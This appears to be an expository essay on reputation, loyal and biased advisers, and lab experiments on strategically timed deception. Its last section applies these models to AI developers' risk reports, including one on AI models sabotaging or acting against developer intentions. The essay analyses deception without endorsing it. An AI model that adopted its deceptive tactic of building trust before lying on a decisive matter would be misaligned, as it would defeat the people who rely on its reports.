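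Yet investors cannot identify a disloyal analyst by optimism alone. Hong and colleagues point out that during the internet boom of the late 1990s, research firms with no investment-banking business made recommendations as optimistic as those of the investment banks. Analysts at mutual funds without investment-banking ties were even more optimistic.

In Hong and colleagues' explanation, the advisers mean well. Some do not understand a new technology and always undervalue it. Those who do understand it exaggerate its prospects so that investors will not mistake them for the others and will listen to them later. Sophisticated investors allow for the exaggeration, but naive ones take it literally, so the price can rise too high. The price would be right on average if every investor were sophisticated. If all of them were naive, the advisers would have no reason to exaggerate, because naive investors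 don't use past forecasts to judge who understands the technology.

In this model, concern for reputation causes the bias instead of restraining it. The model shows only that this could happen, not how often it does. To test whether reputation restrains analysts, researchers would have to compare analysts who face the same conflict of interest but have different amounts of credibility to lose. To test whether analysts exploit the trust they have earned, researchers would also have to check whether the most trusted ones become less honest when their employer has an unusually large deal at stake.

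## How the fear of seeming disloyal distorts honest advice

The well-meaning analysts in Hong and colleagues' model exaggerate so that investors will not think they fail to understand a new technology. An adviser who fears seeming disloyal has a similar problem. Sobel's repeated game leaves this problem out because it assumes that a loyal adviser always tells the truth.

Morris dropped that assumption. His loyal adviser has exactly the listener's aims and wants a good reputation only so that she will listen to him later. One of his examples is a Cold War foreign policy analyst who favoured better relations with Cuba but was not soft on communism. If the analyst said what he thought about Cuba, officials might decide that he was soft on communism and discount his advice on everything else.

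### How a true report can lower a reputation

Suppose the state is 1 if better relations with Cuba would serve the country and 0 if they would not, with equal odds. The analyst's information is right with probability γ, and his reputation is λ (r and p for the company insider). He reports 0 or 1, and an official then picks a number from 0 to 1 for how far to improve relations. As in the single decision, her loss is the weight of the matter times the square of her error. A loyal analyst wants her to get it right, while a biased one wants the highest possible number, whatever the facts. He advises her on two such matters, and she learns the true state after each.

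On the second matter, neither type has a reputation left to protect, so both behave as they would in a single decision: the loyal analyst reports what he believes, and the biased one says 1. The official picks 1 − γ after hearing 0. A report of 1 reaches her with probability λγ + 1 − λ if the state is 1, and with probability λ(1 − γ) + 1 − λ if it is 0. These add up to 2 − λ, so by Bayes' rule the number she picks after hearing 1 is

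(1 − λ + λγ) / (2 − λ).

With a reputation of 0.5 and information that is right 80% of the time, this is 0.9/1.5, or 0.6. It rises to 0.7 with a reputation of 0.8, and to 0.8 with a perfect one. Both types therefore want to reach the second matter with a good reputation, the biased analyst so that he can push the official further and the loyal one so that she will believe him if he has to say 1.

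Suppose the loyal analyst also tells the truth on the first matter. The biased analyst must then report 1 more often than the loyal one, because if reporting 1 did not reduce trust in him, he would do it every time. So a report of 1 always lowers the analyst's reputation and a report of 0 always raises it. When the true state comes out, it can change the size of the effect but not its direction.

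### Biased advisers and opposed advisers

In Sobel's game, and in Bénabou and Laroque's version with imperfect signals, the disloyal adviser wants the opposite of what the listener wants. The direction of his lies depends on the facts, so neither report is suspicious in itself. The table compares this opposed adviser, who always reports the opposite of what he believes, with a biased adviser, who always says 1. Both start with a reputation of 50% and have information that is right 80% of the time.

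| Report | True state | Reputation if a disloyal adviser would be biased | Reputation if a disloyal adviser would be opposed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 44% | 80% |
| 1 | 0 | 17% | 20% |
| 0 | 0 | 100% | 80% |
| 0 | 1 | 100% | 20% |

A listener should check whether an adviser's reports were accurate if she fears he is opposed to her, but should look first at which side they favored if she fears he is biased. An analyst who wrongly advises against better relations with Cuba ends up with a perfect reputation, because a biased analyst would never give that advice. If a biased analyst honestly reported half of his 0s (the findings against better relations), the effects would be smaller but in the same direction. A report of 0 would raise the analyst's reputation to 67%, and a report of 1 that proved true would lower it to 47%.

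The difference also affects how a loyal adviser behaves. When disloyal advisers are opposed, telling the truth never damages a loyal adviser's reputation, so he has no reason to lie. Morris points out that the equilibria in Sobel's and in Bénabou and Laroque's papers would therefore still hold if their loyal advisers were free to lie.

An adviser with a fixed bias can also give truthful advice if his information is perfect, or if he can prove afterwards what he knew. The listener can then treat any false report as proof of disloyalty, so an adviser who cares enough about the second matter will avoid making one. Morris's problem arises when nobody can check an expert's judgement in this way.

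### Why a loyal adviser holds back the truth

Suppose a biased analyst would always say the state is 1. A loyal analyst who believes it is 0 can say so and improve his reputation, but one who believes it is 1 has to choose between telling the truth and protecting his reputation. If the first matter has a weight of 1 and his reputation is 0.5, telling the truth reduces the expected loss on the first matter from 0.52 to 0.20. But the damage to his reputation raises the expected loss on the second matter by about 0.026 times its weight. He therefore does better to say 0 if he gives the second matter more than about twelve times the weight of the first.

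Honest advice becomes even harder once the official expects this. Suppose she thinks that a loyal analyst who believes the state is 1 says so only half the time. She then learns less from a report of 0, so she picks 0.4 after hearing it instead of 0.2, and she picks 0.56 after hearing 1. Saying 0 now does less harm to the first decision, so the loyal analyst prefers to say it if the second matter has only a little more than three times the weight of the first. The biased analyst also has a reason to say 0. If he cares equally about both matters, he gains only 0.16 on the first by saying 1 and expects to lose more than 0.25 on the second. But if both types always say 0, the official learns nothing from the report.

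Morris proves that when the later matter is important enough to the loyal adviser, advice on the first matter conveys no information in any equilibrium (a "babbling" equilibrium). He calls this paradoxical because a stronger wish to look different from a biased adviser makes it impossible to do so.

The prospect of a large matter in the future makes disloyal advisers tell the truth on small matters in Sobel's game, but in Morris's it can make loyal advisers conceal the truth on them. Morris calls the resulting loss of information the *political correctness effect*. It works against the discipline and sorting effects, which benefit the listener, and any of the three can be the largest.

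Morris remarks that concern for reputation silences advisers only on relatively unimportant matters, where silence does the least harm. However, the listener also loses a chance to learn what kind of adviser she has. If the second matter has a weight of 100, babbling raises the official's expected loss on the first from 0.22 to 0.25. An honest first report would have reduced her expected loss on the second from 22 to about 21.3, because she would have learned something about the analyst. A loyal analyst would also be better off if he could commit to telling the truth.

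In these figures, the biased analyst cares equally about the two matters. If he, like the loyal analyst, cares much more about the second, he says 1 less often on the first, so a report of 1 looks less suspicious. If both types give the second matter the same extra weight, this example has an equilibrium in which the loyal analyst tells the truth, however large that weight is. The distortion is therefore most likely when the loyal adviser expects to give advice for many years and the biased one mainly wants to win today's argument. Similarly, Morris finds that when the relationship has no fixed end, even an extremely patient loyal adviser may not tell the truth if a disloyal one would be extremely impatient.

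Some evidence suggests that people hold back views that might make others think badly of them. Braghieri (2024), in *Political Correctness, Social Image, and Information Transmission*, compared college students' private and public answers to sensitive political questions and found that the public answers were different and less informative. Orlando, in *Political opinions under pressure*, puts the loss of information at 30 to 50% and says the study took place at universities in California. Braghieri also found that audiences only partly allowed for the difference, which made the loss worse. However, the students were protecting their social image, not advising someone who would consult them again. The study supports the idea that people avoid incriminating opinions, but it doesn't test Morris's claim that a wish for later influence is enough to make them do so.

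### Advisers who dislike lying

Morris's loyal adviser cares only about the listener's decisions and will lie if that improves them overall. Morris notes that an adviser who also liked telling the truth would find it easier to show that he was loyal. In Pei's *Repeated Communication with Private Lying Cost* (2020), advisers differ only in how much they dislike lying, and listeners cannot see this.

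Suppose an estate agent advises a long series of buyers, one at a time, and a quarter of the houses are worth buying. A buyer gains 1 from a good house and loses 1 on a bad one. The agent earns 1 from every sale, but he loses c in discomfort whenever he makes a false recommendation. Each buyer can see how all his earlier recommendations turned out. Pei calls an agent *ethical* if c is at least 1, because he would not lie even to a buyer who believed him, whereas an agent with a lower c would.

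If buyers knew that c was below 1, the agent could earn no more than 0.25 per buyer, which is what he would get by always telling the truth. He would do better if he could commit to recommending every good house and a third of the bad ones, the most buyers would tolerate (as with the health agency's false alarms). He would then earn 0.5 if lying caused him no discomfort. But buyers wouldn't believe this promise, because he would rather recommend all the bad houses.

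Pei shows that the agent can get much of this benefit without any commitment if buyers are unsure about c, even when they know that no possible agent is ethical. The most that a very patient agent can earn per buyer is

h [1 + (c₁ − c) / (2h + c₁(1 − 2h))],

where h is the share of good houses and c₁ is the highest cost of lying that buyers think possible. An agent with no cost of lying can earn up to 0.42 if c₁ is 0.5, and up to 0.49 if it is 0.9. It doesn't matter how likely buyers think the highest cost is, as long as they think it possible, because a patient agent has time to build the reputation he needs.

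In Pei's equilibrium, even the most scrupulous agent sometimes lies, so a lie need not expose anyone. The other agents usually mix lies with truth. They lie for certain only when buyers are almost sure they are dealing with the most scrupulous kind of agent, and then rebuild their reputation by telling the truth again. An agent who lies too often brings forward a permanent phase in which he earns little. A lie may therefore come between two long runs of true recommendations.

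Every sale in this model has the same stakes, so the agent has no decisive matter to wait for and uses up his reputation a little at a time. The formula gives the most he could earn and doesn't predict what he will earn. In the published version, *Repeated communication with private lying costs*, Pei (2023) calls the main result a proof of concept because it covers only a special class of games.

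The possibility of ethical agents can limit what the others gain. An agent who lies regularly needs cover from more scrupulous ones who also lie now and then. If buyers think that he might be incorruptible, a moderately ethical agent can win their trust by behaving as an incorruptible one would, so he is less willing to provide that cover. When agents can only make recommendations, the unethical ones can do as well as if they could commit themselves only if

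c₁(c* − 1) ≤ 2,

where c* is the lowest cost among the ethical agents. If 1.5 is the only ethical cost that buyers consider possible, the left side is 0.75 and the condition holds. If they also think that an agent might have a cost of 5, it rises to 2.5 and the condition fails.

Pei also finds that an agent may be able to reveal that he is ethical simply by saying so at the start. Sobel remarks that a disloyal adviser would say "You can trust me" as readily as a loyal one, but in Pei's equilibrium, buyers hold an agent who claims to be ethical to complete honesty from then on. Complete honesty earns him 0.25 per buyer, and an unethical agent can earn more by admitting that he is unethical. The claim is credible because no single sale matters much to a patient agent. If one sale were worth more than all the others together, an unethical agent could claim to be ethical, tell the truth until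 that sale and then lie.

### Promises and the record of keeping them

A promise differs from a report because the speaker controls whether it comes true. *A Reputation for Honesty* (Fudenberg, Gao and Pei, 2020) models a firm that tells each new customer what quality it intends to supply. The customer also sees whether the firm kept its earlier promises, but not what those promises were. An honest firm chooses its promises freely and always keeps them, while an opportunistic firm can break them.

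High quality is worth supplying only when the firm's costs are low, so the firm would like customers to believe whatever it announces. But it can face much the same problem as Morris's loyal adviser. If customers think that only an opportunist would promise high quality, they won't trust that promise. An honest firm then announces and delivers low quality. It keeps every promise, but customers learn nothing about its honesty from that, and it sells nothing at a premium.

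The trap disappears if customers know that the firm occasionally has no choice about quality. For example, an inspection might force it to supply high quality, or illness might prevent a contractor from doing so. An honest firm must then promise high quality some of the time, so customers cannot treat the promise as proof of opportunism. Each time the firm keeps a promise they doubted, its reputation rises, so they can doubt it only a limited number of times.

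Suppose the firm's costs are low half the time and it can earn 0.5 per period if customers believe its announcements. In the trap, it earns nothing. If there is a 1% chance each period that it can supply only high quality, and a 1% chance that it can supply only low quality, a very patient firm earns at least 0.46 in every equilibrium.

An honest firm may also make a promise that it later can't keep. In the early 1990s, Archibald Cox Jr. broke a promise of high bonuses at the investment bank First Boston, and many important employees left for its rival Merrill Lynch. The manufacturer Lincoln Electric promised in 1992 to share its domestic profits with its workers, but losses in foreign businesses it had recently bought wiped out the surplus. In *A reputation for honesty*, Fudenberg, Gao and Pei (2022) use the Lincoln Electric case to introduce a version of their model in which honest firms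 sometimes have to break their word. They find that a patient firm can still get the benefits of a reputation for honesty if it usually knows in advance what it will be able to do.

This result can fail if customers see everything the firm has promised and done, instead of only whether it kept its word. An opportunistic firm then has to make the promises an honest firm would make, as well as keep them, and those promises may not be the most profitable. Fudenberg and colleagues give an example in which the firm earns less as a result.

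These results concern what a firm can gain from a reputation, and an opportunistic firm can earn those gains as an honest one does, by keeping its promises. A long record of kept promises is therefore good evidence that keeping them has been worthwhile, but much weaker evidence of what the firm would do if breaking one became worth more than its whole future reputation. The theorems exclude that case because they apply to firms so patient that no single period matters much.

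The listener also needs to know whether the record is complete. *Reputation Effects with Endogenous Records* (Pei 2023) considers firms that can cheaply erase evidence of bad conduct, for example by paying a customer to delete a review. Pei cites research showing that 99.3% of eBay reviews are positive even though a large share of buyers are dissatisfied. In his model, an honest firm always supplies high quality and never erases records, while an opportunistic firm chooses what quality to supply and whether to erase records. Customers see only the records that remain and do not know how long the firm has been in business.

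In this model, a firm can show that it is honest only through a long good record. Customers who expect honest firms to last a long time distrust even a perfect record if it is short, because opportunistic firms that erase their failures tend to have fewer entries left. Pei proves that an opportunistic firm with a long expected life then gains almost nothing overall from building a reputation, even if few firms are opportunistic. This distrust also hurts new honest firms, because customers can't tell them apart from old firms that have deleted their failures.

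## What people do in experiments

The models so far assume that a listener knows how often a disloyal adviser would lie at each stage. Researchers can use laboratory experiments to check whether people reason this way, because the experimenter decides how many advisers are loyal, sets the stakes and sees every lie.

### Twenty reports, one of which counts for more

Ettinger and Jehiel had students in Paris play a twenty-period version of Sobel's game. As in the single decision solved earlier, the listener picked a number from 0 to 1 after each message and earned more the closer it was to the truth, while a human adviser earned more the further away it was. The fifth period had a weight of 5, and every other period had a weight of 1.

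Each baseline session had ten listeners and ten advisers. Eight of the advisers were students, and two were computer programs that always told the truth. The software made each student send 9, 10 or 11 false messages in the twenty periods, so students could choose only when to lie. Listeners knew how many advisers were students and that students lied half the time on average. They did not know what the students were paid for, because Ettinger and Jehiel thought that people outside a laboratory usually have to work out others' aims from their behaviour. Each pair stayed together for a whole game, and everyone played five games.

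In equilibrium, about half of the human advisers should lie in the first period, and others should first lie in each of the next three. Only 14% should follow the deceptive tactic and wait until the fifth period to lie. Waiting should not earn them more, since an adviser should earn about 238 points over the first five periods regardless of when the first lie comes.

The students behaved differently. Ettinger and Jehiel's 2016 working paper covered six baseline sessions, and running four more hardly changed the results.

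| | Equilibrium | Six sessions | All ten sessions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human advisers who followed the deceptive tactic | 14% | 27.5% | 28% |
| Their points over the first five periods | 238 | 362 | 361 |
| Points of advisers who lied earlier | 238 | 297 | 292 |
| Listeners who grew more trusting through the fifth period | 0% | 59% | 57% |
| Listeners who turned cautious in the fifth period | 100% | 24% | 24% |

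The working paper put the equilibrium share of deceivers at 15%. The points for the deceptive tactic include what the programs would have earned if they had lied in the fifth period. The last two rows cover only listeners whose adviser had told the truth four times. Trusting listeners moved closer to the adviser's message, or stayed as close, in every period through the fifth. Cautious listeners did the same for four periods, then moved away in the fifth.

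The deceptive tactic worked because listeners did not allow for it. By the fifth period, an adviser who had not yet lied was slightly more likely to be a student about to lie than a program. Listeners should therefore have picked a number close to 1/2, but on average they moved only about 0.29 away from the message. Over the first five periods, the trusting listeners earned 615 points and the cautious ones 695. The trusting listeners would have done better to ignore the adviser and always pick 1/2, which guaranteed 675 points.

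Listeners made a smaller mistake in the other direction later in the game. Almost every human adviser had lied by the end of the fifth period, so an adviser who had not lied by then was nearly certain to be a program. Yet listeners never fully believed these advisers, even after fifteen or more true reports. They did respond to lies as the theory predicts, picking numbers close to 1/2 on average once they had seen one.

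### Listeners who expect liars to lie at random

Ettinger and Jehiel attribute these results to what they call coarse reasoning. A coarse listener knows how often disloyal advisers lie overall but assumes they are equally likely to lie in every period, so she does not expect one to save his lie for the fifth period.

The table compares her beliefs with those of a listener who knows the equilibrium. Both start out believing there is a 20% chance that the adviser is loyal.

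| True reports so far | Coarse listener: adviser is loyal | Coarse listener: next report is false | Equilibrium: adviser is loyal | Equilibrium: next report is false |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 20% | 40% | 20% | 39% |
| 1 | 33% | 33% | 33% | 31% |
| 2 | 50% | 25% | 47% | 20% |
| 3 | 67% | 17% | 59% | 8% |
| 4 | 80% | 10% | 65% | 35% |

The 80% comes from Bayes' rule. A loyal adviser always tells the truth four times, and an adviser who lies at random does so one time in sixteen, which gives 0.2 / (0.2 + 0.8/16). (The equilibrium figure of 65% would be 62% with the slightly different lying rates in the working paper.)

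The coarse listener overestimates the chance that the adviser is loyal, but her larger mistake is about what a disloyal adviser will do next. She thinks there is a 20% chance that he is disloyal and a 50% chance that he will lie if he is, so she expects only a 10% chance of a false report. In equilibrium, a disloyal adviser who has waited this long is certain to lie. In the first four periods, the two listeners make such similar choices that they would be hard to tell apart.

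Against a coarse listener, an adviser earns more by telling the truth four times and lying in the fifth period than by lying in the first. He earns 36 points from the four truthful periods, 75 fewer than the 111 he would earn over the same periods if he lied in the first. His lie in the fifth period earns him 405 points, 280 more than the 125 he would earn from a listener who already knew he was disloyal.

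Ettinger and Jehiel's theory has coarse advisers as well as coarse listeners. Coarse advisers lie at random because they do not see that a lie now affects how much the listener will trust them later. Rational advisers always follow the deceptive tactic. Rational listeners behave like coarse ones for four periods, so that advisers cannot tell which kind they face, and then pick 1/2 in the fifth. If a quarter of the people in each role are rational, about 27% of human advisers should follow the tactic, made up of all the rational ones and the one in 32 coarse advisers who does so by chance. The theory also predicts that deceivers will earn 371 points, close to the 361 they actually earned.

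The model predicts that advisers who lie earlier will earn only 235 points, but they earned 292. Ettinger and Jehiel think this is because some listeners who had caught a liar tried to guess the truth instead of picking 1/2. Guessing 0 or 1 at random loses half the stakes on average, twice as much as picking 1/2.

Ettinger and Jehiel chose the figure of one quarter to match the share of deceivers, so that match is not evidence for the theory. Stronger support comes from the 24% of listeners who turned cautious, which the same figure fits, and from the deceivers' earnings, which the theory predicts closely.

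In some sessions, listeners also had to estimate the chance that their adviser was a program. The trusting listeners' estimates rose about as much after a true report in the fourth period as after one in the fifth. The cautious listeners' estimates hardly changed after the fourth period but jumped after a true report in the fifth. This is further evidence that the cautious listeners expected a disloyal adviser to lie in the fifth period, and were not just playing safe because more was at stake.

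### What happened when the rules changed

Ettinger and Jehiel also tested the theory's predictions about the weight of the decisive matter and the share of loyal advisers, and changed several other features of the game.

| Version | Tactic, equilibrium | Tactic, observed | Listeners who grew more trusting | Listeners who turned cautious | Points: deceivers | Points: earlier liars |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
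| Baseline | 14% | 28% | 57% | 24% | 361 | 292 |
| Programs are 10% of advisers | 7.5% | 25% | 52% | 25% | 355 | 297 |
| Fifth period has weight 10 | 18% | 19% | 52% | 30% | 675 | 403 |
| Advisers may lie as often as they like | 14% | 28% | 56% | 26% | 336 | 280 |
| Listeners know the advisers' aims | 14% | 19% | 40% | 25% | 317 | 290 |
| Game ends after the fifth period | 14% | 5% | 58% | 18% | 353 | 316 |

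(In the fourth row, the figures for listeners and points come from the last two games.)

Neither prediction held. Halving the number of loyal advisers should have nearly halved the use of the tactic, but its use barely changed. Doubling the weight of the fifth period should have made the tactic more common, but its use fell from 28% to 19%. Ettinger and Jehiel suggest that a heavier period attracts more attention, so more listeners become cautious, and advisers expect this. The 19% is close to the equilibrium figure of 18%, so the frequency alone would not count against Sobel's theory in this version. The earnings do count against it, because deceivers made far more than advisers who lied earlier.

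When listeners knew that human advisers wanted to mislead them, deceivers earned more than advisers who lied sooner in the first two games (375 points against 298, then 386 against 257), but the two groups' earnings did not differ significantly in the last three. Listeners seem to have learned mainly from being deceived. In these sessions, 57% of those who had met a deceiver in an earlier game turned cautious in the fifth period, compared with 16% of those who had not. The baseline showed a weaker version of this pattern, with 30% and 3% in the last two games. These comparisons rest on a few dozen cases at most.

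The strangest result came from the version that stopped after the fifth period, in which only 5% of advisers followed the deceptive tactic. In equilibrium, removing the last fifteen periods makes no difference, because every disloyal adviser has lied by the end of the fifth. Of the 46 advisers who had told the truth three times, 46% lied in the fourth period, and of the 25 who had told it four times, 48% lied in the fifth. This is close to random choice, which would have produced the tactic about 3% of the time.

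Ettinger and Jehiel admit they have no good explanation. They mention that the fifth period may stand out more when it is also the last, and that people may think differently in a simpler game. The advisers' freedom to lie as often as they liked can't be the reason, because advisers in the twenty-period game had the same freedom and used the tactic 28% of the time. The result matters because a decisive matter often ends a relationship, and in the laboratory this kind of deception was rare when the parties had no further dealings, though common when they did.

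### Other explanations

Ettinger and Jehiel doubt that random errors by people who understand the game would produce more deceivers than the ordinary equilibrium, though they did not solve a model of such errors because the listener has too many possible choices. Advisers who chose completely at random would use the tactic only 3% of the time. Advisers who make errors should also be more likely to choose a tactic when it is more profitable, but doubling the weight of the fifth period made deception more profitable without making it more common.

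Another family of theories assumes that people think a fixed number of steps ahead. The simplest adviser lies at random, and the simplest listener believes everything. One step above them, advisers use the deceptive tactic and listeners reason exactly as coarse listeners do. These first two levels fit the data well. A listener who thinks one step further should expect the lie and pick a number 0.8 away from the message in the fifth period, and an adviser one step beyond that should outwit her by telling the truth, but Ettinger and Jehiel saw almost nobody do either.

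Misjudging how many advisers were programs does not seem to explain the results, because listeners who did so should still have become more cautious in the fifth period. Overlooking the weight of the fifth period does not seem to explain them either, because people who overlooked it would have had less reason to save a lie for that period. A dislike of lying also does not seem to be the explanation, because advisers who could choose how often to lie did so 46% of the time.

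The instructions are harder to rule out as a cause. Listeners in the baseline heard that human advisers lied half the time, which is the figure a coarse listener relies on, but heard nothing about the advisers' aims. Telling listeners the advisers' aims reduced the share who were trusting from 57% to 40%. Every version gave listeners an average lying rate, either at the start or after the first game, so we can learn more from the experiment about how people use such an average than about what they do without one. People outside the laboratory often know something similar, such as the proportion of complaints against a profession, without knowing when its members are most likely to cheat.

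### Lies that nobody can catch

In these games the listener always learned whether the adviser had lied, but claims about a business are often harder to check. In *The Way People Lie in Markets*, Tergiman and Villeval (2019) let students in Lyon choose between lies that could be exposed and lies that could not.

A student playing a project manager saw three cards, each with an even chance of showing a star, and told an investor how many stars there were. The investor could keep 100 tokens or invest them. The computer then turned over one of the three cards. An investor who had invested received 300 tokens if the card showed a star and 30 if it was blank. The manager earned 230 tokens if the investor invested and 30 if not, whatever the card showed. Managers were therefore biased advisers of the kind Morris describes.

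A blank card exposes a manager who claimed three stars, but the card can't expose a manager who claimed two, because either result is consistent with that claim. The table shows how often managers told each lie when they had the opportunity, excluding the few who never lied.

| Lie | Chance that the card exposes it | New partner every period | Same partner throughout |
|---|---|---|---|
| Three stars when there are none | 100% | 28% | 1% |
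| Three stars when there is one | 67% | 31% | 3% |
| Three stars when there are two | 33% | 42% | 17% |
| One or two stars when there are fewer | 0% | 52% | 47% |

With a lasting partner, managers almost stopped telling the lies most likely to be exposed, but they told deniable lies about as often as before (the fall from 52% to 47% is not statistically significant). They had good reason to avoid being caught, because investors with a lasting partner invested only 16% of the time in the period after catching a lie, compared with 58% after periods in which they had caught none. Nearly half of the managers with lasting partners claimed three stars only when it was true, and the only lies they told were ones they could deny.

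Tergiman and Villeval conclude that reputation makes people hide their lies better instead of making them more honest. This is slightly too strong, since the share of false announcements fell from 50% to 31%. But investors earned about 155 tokens a period with or without a lasting partner, and would have earned roughly 165 if they had known the true number of stars. Dishonest advice was still better than none, since investors who received no announcements earned 137.

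Competition did not make managers more honest either. When two managers competed for the same investor throughout the game, they lied roughly as often as a single manager did. But an investor who caught one manager lying could switch to the other instead of giving up on investing, and average earnings rose to 180 tokens. Earnings would have been about 201 tokens with full information.

An investor could have caught a deniable liar by counting how often he announced two or three stars. An honest manager sees that many half the time, so his chance of announcing them in ten periods running is only about one in a thousand. As with Bénabou and Laroque's insider, such a run is strong evidence of lying, even though no single announcement proves anything. A listener who only checks whether anyone has ever caught her adviser lying will miss this evidence.

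The stakes were the same in every period, so nobody had a decisive matter to wait for. The experiment shows how people deceive repeatedly when they can avoid exposure. It also suggests, as Garbo's case did, that an adviser can lie on the largest matter without losing his reputation if he can deny the lie.

### Advisers who resist temptation

In *Fool Me Once*, Cooper, Hamman and Weber (2020) asked whether advisers would give up an immediate gain to keep their listeners' trust. Subjects at Florida State University played in groups of five investors and one adviser. Each investor could keep 7 units or invest them. Those who invested received one unit for each person who invested, plus units equal to the project's quality, a whole number from 0 to 5. The adviser had an estimate of the quality that was right 80% of the time, and recommended investing or not investing.

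The adviser earned 10 if everyone invested in a project of quality 1 or higher, or if nobody invested in a project of quality 0. Otherwise the adviser earned 2. This tempted the adviser to get all five investors to invest in a project of quality 1, even though each would then receive 6 instead of the 7 she could have kept.

Most advisers sometimes held back. Over twenty rounds, only 12 of the 84 advisers in the main versions consistently recommended investing whenever it would have paid them. Another 24 held back when their estimate was 1, and 20 were even more cautious. The other 28 followed no consistent rule.

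Restraint seems to have increased advisers' earnings. In groups that had invested little before they had an adviser, advisers who recommended investing on every estimate except 0 and 1 were more than twice as likely as the others to have above-average earnings. Since advisers chose their own rules, the successful ones may have differed in other ways. Cooper and colleagues therefore tried a program that recommended investing on every estimate above 0. Investors followed its advice 67% of the time, compared with 80% for human advisers in the baseline, and its bolder recommendations did not significantly benefit the adviser. But investors knew they were dealing with a program, which may itself have made them less willing to follow it.

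After an adviser recommended a project that turned out to have a quality of 0 or 1, fewer investors in the group followed the adviser's next two recommendations to invest. By the third, the drop was no longer statistically clear. The adviser's information could be wrong, so a bad recommendation did not prove bad faith.

A poor record also hurt advisers when they moved to new groups, where investors could see how the advisers' earlier recommendations had turned out. On average, 4.1 of the five investors followed a recommendation to invest when the adviser had given no bad advice before, compared with 2.9 when the adviser had given bad advice at least twice. The effect remained when Cooper and colleagues isolated the bad advice that came from misleading estimates, so advisers lost credibility through bad luck as well as greed.

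It is less clear that investors were judging the adviser's honesty. In another version, they saw the same estimate as the adviser, so the adviser could no longer deceive them about it. An average of 4.0 of the five investors still followed a recommendation to invest, the same as in the baseline. An investor could profit only if others invested too, and she could use the recommendation to predict what they were likely to do. Much of the trust in this experiment was confidence that the other investors would follow the recommendation.

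Sobel would also expect this restraint from a disloyal adviser who was waiting for higher stakes. The experiment was not designed to vary the stakes from round to round, so it cannot show how many of the careful advisers would have stayed careful if one project had been worth more than all the others combined.

### From students to organisations

Most subjects in these experiments were students playing for small sums. Ettinger and Jehiel paid an average of €15.45, usually for five complete games, so a whole game was worth about €3 and the decisive lie was worth only part of that. In Tergiman and Villeval's experiment, persuading an investor was worth €10, but only if the computer later picked that period for payment.

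Larger sums could change behaviour in either direction. Tergiman and Villeval cite earlier experiments in which people usually deceived others more often when they had more to gain. But an organisation with millions at stake can pay someone to consider what an adviser might do next. In Ettinger and Jehiel's experiment, doubling the weight of the decisive period from 5 to 10 made listeners slightly more cautious and deception less common. That is only one comparison, and the theory's most worrying cases involve a matter a hundred times as large as the others.

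Unlike a professional adviser, a student who lies in a laboratory breaks no law or professional rule and risks no career, so the experiments may exaggerate how readily people deceive. Still, Tergiman and Villeval cite research that found misconduct records for about 7% of financial advisers in the United States, roughly a quarter of whom were repeat offenders. Like the SEC's cases, these records omit undetected lies.

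None of these results measures how common disloyal advisers are. Ettinger and Jehiel made eight in ten advisers disloyal by paying them to mislead, and 28% of those disloyal advisers used the deceptive tactic. That figure describes how people time their lies once they have been given a reason to lie.

The findings about listeners are more likely to carry over, because their mistake does not depend on the size of the payment. They consider how often people lie but not when people would most want to. Experience reduces this mistake, but Ettinger and Jehiel point out that new people keep replacing experienced ones. They retell a story from the psychologist Robert Cialdini about a waiter named Vincent. When a large party ordered, Vincent would advise the first person against the dish she had chosen and suggest a cheaper one. Having shown that he was on the diners' side, he could sell them expensive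 wine. Diners who came only once could not learn to expect this, as regular customers might have.

An organisation may be in the same position as that party. The students faced a decisive period in every game, learned immediately whether their adviser had lied, and could apply the lesson in the next game minutes later. An organisation may face only one decision of that size in many years, so the students' first games are a better guide to its behaviour than their last.

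## AI developers' risk reports as the statements of an informed adviser

Companies that develop advanced AI know more about their models than outsiders do, and they gain from being free to train and sell them. Some publish risk reports that assess how dangerous their models are and how well their safeguards work. In October 2025, Anthropic, the American company behind the Claude models, released an early one, *Anthropic's Pilot Sabotage Risk Report*. In it, Bowman, Wagner and colleagues judged that there was a very low, though not fully negligible, risk that the company's models would contribute substantially to a catastrophe by acting on their own in misaligned ways, that is, against their developer's intentions. Most readers of such a report cannot inspect the models.

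### How the parts match

| Part of the adviser model | Counterpart |
|---|---|
| Adviser | the developer |
| Listener | regulators, customers, staff and investors |
| State | how capable the models are and how well the safeguards work |
| Message | a risk report, or a statement that a model is below a danger threshold |
| Small matter | a report on a weak model that few people think dangerous |
| Decisive matter | a report on a model so capable that the truth could delay or stop it |
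| Loyalty | willingness to report bad news when it is expensive |

The listener is the part of Sobel's model that fits developers' reports least well. Sobel's listener makes the decision, but a developer usually decides for itself whether to train or release an AI model. Its report matters because other people could interfere with its plans. A regulator could open an inquiry, for example, or customers could switch to a competitor. These listeners also want different things, and an investor who plans to sell within a year might benefit from a false report that endangers the public.

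The developer resembles Morris's biased adviser more than Sobel's enemy. It would like the public to believe that the risk is low, whether or not this is true, but it doesn't want the public to be wrong. A loyal developer would report a high risk even if that meant losing a profitable model, while a disloyal one would report a low risk whatever the risk was.

The message is also less clear than in the economists' models. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (August 2026) presents its case on misalignment as eight claims, with wording such as "somewhat unlikely" and "likely to be mitigated". It also lists changes since the previous report to Anthropic's thresholds for automated AI research and for novel biological and chemical weapons. Because the adviser writes the definitions and can revise them, a reader who compares two reports has to check that "below the threshold" refers to the same threshold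 in both.

### Why a statement fits better than a promise

A developer meets the conditions of the adviser model when it announces that its newest AI system is below the threshold for some dangerous ability. The system either has the ability or lacks it when the developer speaks. The developer has better evidence than its audience, and the audience has to respond before it can find out which is true.

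A promise to pause if a model crosses the threshold is about something the developer has not yet done. When the developer makes the promise, the only hidden fact is what it intends, and it may not know how it would act under pressure.

A developer's promise to pause above a threshold still depends on its own report of whether a model has crossed it. If it reports every model as below the threshold, it can avoid pausing without openly breaking the promise.

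### What a reassuring statement is worth

Let b be the probability, before the developer speaks, that a new model is below the threshold, and p the probability that the developer is loyal. Assume for now that the developer knows the answer, that a loyal one tells the truth, and that a disloyal one always says "below". By Bayes' rule, once the developer has said "below", the probability that this is true is

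b / [b + (1 − b)(1 − p)].

| Probability beforehand that the model is below | After the statement, if p = 0.5 | After the statement, if p = 0.8 |
|---|---|---|
| 99% | 99.5% | 99.8% |
| 90% | 95% | 98% |
| 50% | 67% | 83% |
| 20% | 33% | 56% |

The same statement from the same developer leaves much more doubt when the model is close to the threshold. With p = 0.5, the remaining chance that the model is over the threshold is 0.5% in the first row and 33% in the third.

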